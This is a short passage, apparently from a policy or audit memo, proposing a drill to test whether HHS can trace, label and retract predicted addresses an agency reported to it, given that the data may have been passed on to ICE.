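The drill should also cover the federal route. The agency keeps its own list of every predicted address it has reported to HHS. In the drill, it gives HHS the case numbers for 40 of them and asks HHS to find those addresses, mark them as predictions and name everyone who has received them. HHS may be able to correct its own database, but after the January file it would have trouble promising the same for ICE. If HHS cannot promise that, the agency should assume it can never withdraw a prediction once it is in the federal file.
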